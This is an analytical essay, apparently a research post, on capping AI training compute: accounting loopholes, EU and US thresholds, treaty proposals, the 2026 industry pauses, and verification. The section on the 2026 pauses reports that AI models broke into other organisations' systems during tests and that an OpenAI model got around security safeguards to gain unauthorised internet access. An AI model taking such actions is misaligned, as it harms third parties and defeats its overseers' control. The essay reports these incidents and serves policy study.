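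The words "on most work" also allow for important exceptions. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on eight of 13 benchmarks, yet Buntz reports that Anthropic's documentation described Opus 5 as no more capable overall. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* acknowledges that Opus 5 was behind Mythos 5, a restricted model, on cybersecurity. But Anthropic had deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so that gap may have nothing to do with size. If a cap is meant to limit dangerous abilities, a developer's choice of training tasks could matter as much as the number of parameters.

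### When nobody trains the larger model

Distillation, pruning and quantisation all start from a larger or more precise model. If a pledge limits only the size of the models a company releases, the company can train a large model, keep it internal and sell a distilled version. Some laws might then count the compute used to train the large model, though Ansari notes that regulators also lack independent checks on distillation.

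A ban on training any model above a certain size would leave developers with only their existing large models as teachers for smaller ones. A student can still surpass its teacher through reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. This is harder on tasks whose answers are difficult to check, and it doesn't increase the number of facts the student can store.

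If the ban covers only some companies, developers can still distill the others' models. How much they can gain this way is disputed. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, replied that Fable 5 had been public for too short a time for that. The dates Buntz gives support Hancock: Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July after a suspension of almost three weeks, and Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July.

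Small models have improved while leading developers kept training larger ones. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year, through open models that can run on a personal computer. Small models probably improve this quickly partly because they learn from larger ones, through distillation or by training on text the larger models generated. A size cap on every developer would gradually remove this source of improvement, so it could limit capability more than small models' recent progress suggests.

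## Compute that a training cap does not count

Estimates of a model's training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out earlier test runs and anything the developer does to the model afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard. If a pledge uses "training compute" in this sense, the developer can still put as much compute as it likes into reinforcement learning, synthetic data, a teacher model or longer reasoning. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have closed some of these gaps, but their rules on what compute to count differ.

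### Practice attempts and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, a model has to write an attempt before the developer can reward it. Writing is inference and takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, while training on the result takes about six. Suppose a model writes 100 attempts of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. The writing then takes about 200 operations for every 60 the training takes, so a rule that counts only the training would cover about 23% of the total.

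The share of compute that goes into changing the network can be far smaller. Erben and colleagues examine AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through future positions, and it then trained its network on the moves that the search favoured. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training about 10^11, so less than 0.2% of the compute went into changing the network. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which made this much self-play worthwhile. Among the tasks of language models, mathematics and programming are the most like Go in this respect, because a computer can check many of the answers.

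Synthetic data can also raise a small model's score with little additional training compute. On GSM8K, a test of school-level math problems, models used to need about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Erben and colleagues cite a study that fine-tuned much smaller models on high-quality synthetic data. A 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 45% to 68% with additional compute equal to about 2% of its original training compute, and a 125-million-parameter model reached 63%.

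That evidence covers one kind of problem. Smaller models appear to lack larger models' ability to reason flexibly across subjects, and Erben and colleagues conclude that later techniques work only on a model that has had enough pretraining. The amount needed may be small, however. They cite research that found reasoning improves across many benchmarks at roughly 1.6 billion parameters. A developer can train a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens with less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, far below most caps that governments or researchers have proposed.

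### Earlier models and teachers

A cap on each training run also leaves out the compute already used to train the weights that the run starts from. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP one year and continues training the same weights with another 9 × 10^24 FLOP the next. Both runs comply, but the resulting model has been trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could also use the old weights to initialize a larger network.

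Adding up all the compute behind a set of weights can overstate a model's capability. Some developers train several copies of a model in parallel and then merge them by combining their weights. Four copies trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues point out that merging models doesn't raise capability in proportion to the compute. They warn that a threshold favours methods that use little counted compute, and may discourage methods that need a lot of compute now but would be valuable later.

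Distillation produces the widest gap between possible counts. Take a teacher that took 10^26 FLOP to train and has 400 billion active parameters. If it writes a trillion tokens of training text, the writing takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP then has one of three totals:

- 5 × 10^24 FLOP, if the rule counts only the student's own training;
- 5.8 × 10^24, if it also counts the teacher's writing;
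- about 1.06 × 10^26, if it counts the teacher's training as well.

The last figure is about 20 times the first. It includes the teacher's compute, which the student's abilities depended on, but a developer that trained ten students from the same teacher would report that compute ten times. A company-wide total could count it once.

### More compute for each answer

A developer can also raise capability without changing the weights by using more inference compute. Epoch AI reports a roughly tenfold saving in training compute for early reasoning models, which comes from longer answers as well as extra post-training.

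How much inference it takes to replace a given amount of training depends on the task. Repeated sampling, in which a model tries the same problem many times, shows why. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that on a routine task the planned model would succeed 30% of the time and the model trained under the cap would succeed 10% of the time. With four attempts, the capped model has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once, slightly better than the planned model's single attempt. On a harder task, where the planned model would succeed 3% of the time and the capped model 0.01%, the capped model needs about 305 attempts to match the planned model's single attempt. If its chance of success per attempt is effectively zero, more attempts don't help.

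The formula also overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. Attempts by the same model aren't independent, because they tend to repeat the same mistakes. A person or program then has to pick out the successful attempt. Tests can do this for computer code, but there is no comparable test for a business plan. Choosing the most common answer works only when the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

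The compute needed to serve a model also limits how far longer answers can make up for a cut in training. Suppressing half the training text of the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier to meet a pledge would save about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the model compensated by writing 20,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, the extra tokens would take 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP per answer. That would use up the saving after about 110 million answers, or just over two days at 50 million answers a day.

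The developer would also need more chips for as long as it offered the service. If H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, 50 million short answers a day would occupy about 200 of them, and 50 million long answers would occupy about 4,000. The actual number of chips would be higher, because generating each new word also requires computation over all the text already written.

Extra inference requires much less hardware when it is used for a small number of valuable questions. A research team that asks 1,000 questions a day, and has the model make 100 long attempts at each, needs only about eight H100s on the same assumptions. Extra inference is therefore a much better substitute for training compute inside the company than in a product with many millions of users. A training cap might slow AI research less than its supporters hope, because a developer's own researchers could be the users who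 lose least.

A developer can make some of the gains from many long attempts permanent by training the model on its best answers. AlphaGo Zero improved this way: its search found better moves, and the network then learned to predict them. The next version of a language model may solve in one short answer a problem that took its predecessor many long attempts. A cap that counts only pretraining leaves out the compute used to generate the answers and the compute used to train on them.

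### What current laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

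As a general rule, companies should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that isn't public. If a model generates 100 samples and the company trains on ten, the company counts the compute used to generate all 100. It also counts the compute used to produce any weights that it merges into the model or uses as a starting point.

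But the Commission allows companies to leave out several large items:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- tests of the model that don't improve it;
- exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it;
- the training of separate models that score the main model's attempts;
- the training of a teacher used in distillation.

On a literal reading, a company could reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data, though its rivals could then use the data too. The student in the example above would count as 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, even though its teacher is ten times above the threshold. A company that trained both might still be subject to the rules, because the Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. It mentions distillation as one reason for defining "model" so broadly.

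Erben and colleagues, who were advising the Commission's research service, proposed a different rule. They would count computation that changes the final model's parameters or creates training material specific to the model's current state, such as AlphaGo Zero's games. They would leave out computation used to generate standard datasets that other developers could reuse. The Commission's test is whether the data is public, which is easier to check than whether others could reuse it.

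A more lenient rule applies when another company modifies a model. That company becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could use almost 10^25 FLOP more, which is nearly the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming a provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the limits that apply if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure: a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

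California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same wording (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

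The original RAISE Act could cover a model distilled from a frontier model even if training the distilled model took fewer than 10^26 operations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this provision, along with a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million in compute. A distilled model now falls under the definition only if its own total exceeds 10^26 operations.

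It is also unclear how New York's law applies when one company further trains another's model. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total passes the threshold, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", so the second company may not be covered. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model.

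| Compute used for | EU AI Act (10^25) | California SB 53 (10^26) | New York RAISE Act (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned in the definition | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Training a distillation teacher | Not counted | Not mentioned in the definition | Distillation provision removed |
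| Answering users | Not counted | Not mentioned in the definition | Not mentioned in the definition |

None of these laws bans training above its threshold. In the EU, a company that does so has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The two American laws mainly require transparency, and New York places its fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

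### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements go further and would ban some training outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which specify thresholds: a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table gives the figures as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

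| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Post-training | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that raise capability | Banned above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
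| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Banned above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

"Regulated" means monitored in the proposal by Scher and colleagues, and licensed in those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre.

The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of 1,000. Under the 10^24 FLOP limit, a developer could train the 70-billion-parameter model but not Llama 3 405B, which took 38 times that much compute. Under the 10^27 FLOP limit, a developer could train a model with 26 times the compute of Llama 3 405B, but would need a licence.

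Only two of the four restrict post-training separately. Such a limit matters most for models trained before the agreement, since a ban on new large runs doesn't affect them. The ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would have ruled out the fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, which took about 3.5 × 10^23. It would still allow some 200 steps like the one that raised Tülu 405B's average score by three points, so it would slow this kind of improvement but not end it. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence when a modification raises capability. This avoids having to choose a compute limit, but someone has to measure the change in capability.

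Unlike a limit on total FLOP, a limit on speed also restricts synthetic data, reinforcement learning and inference if it covers every use of a cluster. It can restrict training too, by slowing large runs. A cluster with a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40% of that peak. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, a cluster would need less than ten months. Miotti and colleagues' speed limit would therefore stop a single cluster from training a model anywhere near their ceiling for total compute in a reasonable time.

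Developers could get around a limit on each cluster by training one model across several clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. They focus on pretraining because its size is sometimes a proxy for risk, but accept that future agreements may have to cover inference or post-training.

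### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these gaps. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, which doesn't require an exact measure of risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a threshold should come with a way to update it.

The EU allows exceptions to its 10^25 FLOP threshold in both directions. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A distilled model with a low compute total could therefore still come under those rules, provided that the Commission learned how capable it was.

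This defence works for a threshold that triggers scrutiny, but not for a promised cut. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, which is close enough to tell whether a model is roughly at the frontier. Suppose a company promises to cut its training compute by 20%, from 10^26 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. With a 30% error, a run reported as 8 × 10^25 could really have taken 1.04 × 10^26, slightly more than before the cut. Erben and colleagues would also let companies skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total, so the untracked part could be nearly as large as the cut.

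### The clauses a pledge needs

A pledge to cap training compute must specify the unit and the method of calculation. A company can estimate training FLOP from the model's size and the amount of training text, or from the number, speed and running time of its chips. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of these estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. With a gap that size, a company could report a 29% cut while using the same amount of compute, by choosing the method that gives the higher estimate for its old model and the one that gives the lower estimate for its new model. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A cap in chip-hours would be looser, because an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per hour at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

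A good starting point is the Commission's approach, which is to count everything that contributes to capability and list the exceptions. A pledge should be stricter than the Commission about teacher models and at least require the company to report their training compute separately. It should also specify how to treat answers that the model writes for customers and the company later uses as training text. If the aim is to restrict deployable capability, research and serving need their own limits, since the company can move chips to them from the capped run.

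The baseline for a cut should be a published number, calculated the same way as the new total. If the old figure includes post-training and the new one doesn't, part of the cut is only a change in accounting. The last released model is a more reliable baseline than an unpublished plan, though using it makes the cut look smaller when training runs are growing.

A limit on each run should come with a limit on total training compute over a period, such as any 12 consecutive months, so that the company can't get around it by splitting its training into several runs. The pledge also has to cover work done before it takes effect. Otherwise the company could generate synthetic data before the start date, or continue training an old model and count only the new operations.

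Finally, the pledge needs a rule for revision. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators review thresholds twice a year. Starting in 2028, New York's new oversight office can recommend changes to the law in its annual reports. California's criteria for reviewing its definitions include how easily outsiders can verify who is covered, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A pledge meant to hold capability down also needs a limit that falls as training methods improve, and the company shouldn't be able to raise that limit on its own.

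For a company whose last model took 10^26 FLOP, the central terms might read:

> During 2027 the company will train no model with more than 5 × 10^25 operations at any precision, and will use no more than 10^26 on all training combined. Both totals include the compute used for post-training, discarded attempts, generating private synthetic data and training any reused weights, whenever that work took place. The company will publish the training compute of any teacher model. The limit for each model is half the total for the company's last model, counted the same way. Both limits fall by 24% each quarter, to offset a threefold annual gain in efficiency, and the company may raise them only with the consent of an outside auditor.

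## The pauses, delays and compute shifts announced in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google and Meta reported similar cases. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by pausing some training, holding back models and moving staff and chips to safety work.

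None of these steps capped a model's training compute or size, and most were meant to make time for safety work. The companies did not promise that customers would get less capable AI, so a company that kept releasing better models was not acting in bad faith. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked developers to improve capabilities more slowly but added that progress "will still seem fast". The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also explains that his term "pacing" doesn't mean halting training. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to the company. Some of the steps may still have been operational reductions.

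### Mythos, held back from February to June

The longest delay of the year involved no cut in training. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model, which it had already trained, was too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to release publicly. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This put the capability available to the public about four months behind what Anthropic could have released. The effect on the company was much smaller because it still had the weights. Outsiders could see when Fable 5 came out, but they have only Amodei's word that Mythos could have come out in February.

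### OpenAI's August pause and GPT-6 Astra

In August OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). The terms of the pause did not cover pretraining or serving customers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

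A pause delays a product only if the product was waiting for the paused work. If Astra still needed two weeks of reinforcement learning, the pause delayed its release by two weeks, unless safety tests would have taken that long anyway. Holding back OpenAI's large run probably did not affect Astra, because the run restarted only six days before Astra's release. Any effect would be on a later model.

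The pause therefore delayed Astra by at most about two weeks relative to OpenAI's own plan. It did not reduce the capability OpenAI offered below the level before the pause, since Astra became its new flagship. Nobody outside the company could check when training stopped and restarted.

### Anthropic's pause of riskier training

During reinforcement learning, a model practises in simulated settings called training environments, such as a computer with software tools. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

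Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

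Staff time was probably the main input that fell. Chips can keep running with fewer people to direct them, so the loss would appear later, as fewer new experiments and features. The paused environments may also have left Claude with less practice at particular tasks, which a general test score might not show. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but without the original schedule, outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been released earlier or been better.

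Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### OpenAI's September pause

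OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a delay to the training of OpenAI's most powerful models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quotes the company as also pausing evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

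Tool use means letting a model operate software, such as running code or searching the web. AI agents that help with research depend on it, so a company that switches it off for its best models has to do that work with weaker models or with people. Going by OpenAI's wording, the pause immediately lowered the company's deployable capability below its level the week before. Few of the year's other steps did this. The products OpenAI already sold seem to have stayed in service.

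OpenAI also moved staff. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The engineers used AI models to help secure the company's systems. Like Anthropic's reassignments, this figure measures staff effort and gives little information about compute.

It is unclear when the pause ended. In September OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI could judge. Altman and Brockman write about the pause in the past tense in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, but don't give an end date.

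The loss figures that OpenAI published in November don't settle the matter. As thezvi notes, they show a large improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. But they don't show when OpenAI trained these models, and some or all of that pretraining may have come before the pause.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behavior, according to KTVU.

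Like any cancellation after training, this one was an operational reduction for customers but not a nominal reduction in training. The reduction lasts until OpenAI offers customers something as good. OpenAI lost internal use of the model only to the extent that the September pause covered it. Freedom Bunker relays a report that both OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more capable than anything they have shipped. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates, but it is consistent with the decision to shelve a finished model.

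OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost. A model like this could be an improvement for a customer with a fixed budget. Suppose Astra solves a certain kind of programming problem 30% of the time and Sol solves it 27% of the time. For the price of one attempt by Astra, the customer can buy five by Sol. If those five attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 79% of the time. The real figure would be lower because repeated attempts by the same model are not independent.

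Sol can't make up for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on problems that only GPT-6.1 Astra could solve. Capability may therefore have fallen at the top of the range that autumn while rising at prices most customers could afford. Outsiders can check part of this by comparing Sol with GPT-6 Astra, but they can't compare either with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### A share of compute for safety work

OpenAI's Mark Chen told MIT Technology Review that 5% to 10% of compute had moved to safety work. No other step discussed here comes with a compute figure. If the percentage is a share of all compute, and all of it came from R&D, then R&D aimed at capabilities lost at least 10% to 20% of its compute, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. If it is a share of R&D compute, the loss could be as low as 5%.

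OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, also according to Epoch AI. At that rate, capabilities research would be back to its previous amount of compute about two and a half weeks after a 5% loss, or two and a half months after a 20% loss. It would still have 5% to 20% less compute than planned for as long as the shift lasted. By comparison, capabilities research loses about 70% of its compute in Larsen and Dean's example of a large reallocation.

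The shift is probably a small operational reduction relative to OpenAI's plan. Some safety work also improves the product, for instance by making a model follow instructions more reliably. Outsiders have no record of OpenAI's compute use before and after the shift, so the evidence for it is Chen's statement.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Anthropic first disclosed its delay to investors in its S-1, the document a company files before listing its shares, which appeared on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, which quotes the filing, Anthropic had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. The shares began trading on 19 November, after a record offering that raised $81 billion.

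Amodei said on 30 November that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to the Associated Press, he said that no security incident had prompted the decision, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The company is using the time to set up computing clusters that better protect its weights. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security, and more than 100 others will follow. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with Mythos 5.2 limited to vetted organisations.

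By the end of the month, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has been slower to launch models internally, and that Amodei described the delays as "costly". The release pause could affect customers sooner than the training delay will, because it applies to models Anthropic has already trained.

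The effect of the training delay depends partly on how Anthropic uses the chips in the meantime. Leading models take two to four months to pretrain, so six weeks is between a third and two-thirds of a run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic has finished pretraining one set of models and will now use its compute for post-training, as part of a natural cycle. If so, the delay may have changed little. If Anthropic instead had to postpone the run and use the chips for something else, the next model will be late, but existing models may get more post-training than planned.

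The later start also allows a larger run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If the size of its training runs keeps pace, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 17% more compute. If methods also improve threefold a year, the run's effective compute can be about a third higher than it would have been in November. The next model could therefore be somewhat better than planned, which would make up for part of the delay.

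Amodei says that leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Rivals have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and that the model was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. But Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about as much this autumn. If he is right, Anthropic may have lost no ground to its closest rival.

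### The 14-day wait

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work are exempt. Amodei compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

During those two weeks, the capability Anthropic can deploy for one kind of work is that of its older models. This is by definition an operational reduction, with a named task and a stated period, though it may be very small.

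METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled gives a rough upper limit on the progress lost. Tech Trenches reports that METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR found about 80% of the speed-up probably comes from Anthropic's own use of AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8, or 40% of the current pace. Without any of that help for 14 days, Anthropic would lose 5.6 days of progress at the current pace. At the ends of METR's range, it would lose 2.6 and 7.5 days.

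The actual loss is smaller, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model made their work 10% faster than the old one did, 14 days without it would set them back less than a day and a half. METR's estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. This could have a much larger effect. Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 and its joint release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were 48 days apart. If it finished training frontier models at similar intervals, a 60-day wait would keep its capabilities researchers from ever working with the newest one.

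Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work. It found no mention in Amodei's essay of anyone checking the 14 days or logging which jobs use the new model. This is a serious weakness, because the same experiment can serve both purposes. For example, a study of why a model makes mistakes may make the model safer and also show how to train a better one.

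### Comparison with the three baselines

The table classifies each step by its probable effect on the capability the developer can deploy. "Before the step" compares that capability with the best the developer already had in use, and "developer's plan" compares it with what the developer would have had without the step.

| Step | Before the step | Developer's plan | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | No fall | About four months' delay for the public | Lost part of its lead, according to Amodei |
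| OpenAI's August pause | No fall | Up to two weeks' delay for Astra | Unclear, as Anthropic also paused some training |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training | No fall visible in products | Probably a small loss on some tasks | Unclear, as OpenAI also paused some training |
| OpenAI's September pause | Fell inside the company | Reduced for an unknown period | Lost ground, according to OpenAI |
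| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No fall | Reduced for customers | Weaker product than planned |
| OpenAI's shift of compute to safety | No fall | Probably a small reduction | Small loss if rivals made no similar shift |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No fall | Up to about six weeks' delay for the next model | Up to six weeks of its lead |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No fall, as older models stay in use | A few days at most for each new model | Small loss if only Anthropic waits |

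Most of the steps look like no reduction at all against the first baseline and like a modest one against the second.

### Doubts about the slowdown and its motives

Many critics point to continued model releases. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down. Tech Trenches notes that Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

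These releases are weak evidence that nothing slowed down. A training delay that began in November could not have affected models already on sale that month. Anthropic's prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker. With such a schedule, customers may see no gap in releases until months after a training run is delayed. An unusually long wait for the model that Anthropic plans to start in January would be better evidence of a slowdown, though only Anthropic knows how long the wait would otherwise have been.

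Other critics suspect a commercial motive. One user on X accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting this as restraint. Tech Trenches observes that the same delay was a risk for investors before the listing and became evidence of safety leadership afterwards, but concedes that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, which one critic takes as a sign that investors did not expect a six-week delay to hurt the company. But MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise is poor evidence either way. Alberto had already found, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that readings of the September essay ranged from a marketing ploy to a proposal far too weak for the danger.

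The companies reply that they lose money and competitive position by slowing down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Anthropic's prospectus is stronger evidence because misleading investors carries legal risk. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures could reduce revenue and "slow our capability gains relative to competitors". However, a delay that hurts a company commercially can also improve its reputation or help its case for regulation, so proof of the harm would not rule out a commercial motive.

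Some critics accept that the companies slowed down but think they did far too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Other critics don't want a slowdown. President Trump dismissed the September proposal by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told AI companies to police themselves without a cartel.

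Without a common rule, a company that pauses can't be sure its rivals will do the same. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's statement that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

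## Verifying declared training compute and model size

If an outsider could check what AI developers declare about their training, each developer could slow down with more confidence that its rivals were doing the same. According to Erben and colleagues, the checker has to confirm both that the training compute a developer declares for a run is correct and that the developer has no undeclared runs. Model size needs the same two checks, since a developer could misstate the size of a model or not declare a larger one.

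To check a declared training run, an auditor needs good records of that run. Ruling out an undeclared run is much harder, because the auditor has to account for all the chips the developer could have used.

### Two calculations for a declared run

A developer can calculate a run's training compute from the model's design, using the 6ND rule, or from the hardware that trained it:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

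Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Suppose a developer declares a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so together the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The run should therefore take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. The model's size and training data should give the same total. At about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 2 trillion active parameters and 42 trillion training tokens would need about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

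The two calculations use different records. Token and parameter counts come from the engineers' files, while chip counts and dates also appear in invoices and cluster logs. A developer that wanted to report half the true figure would have to change both sets of records so that they still agreed.

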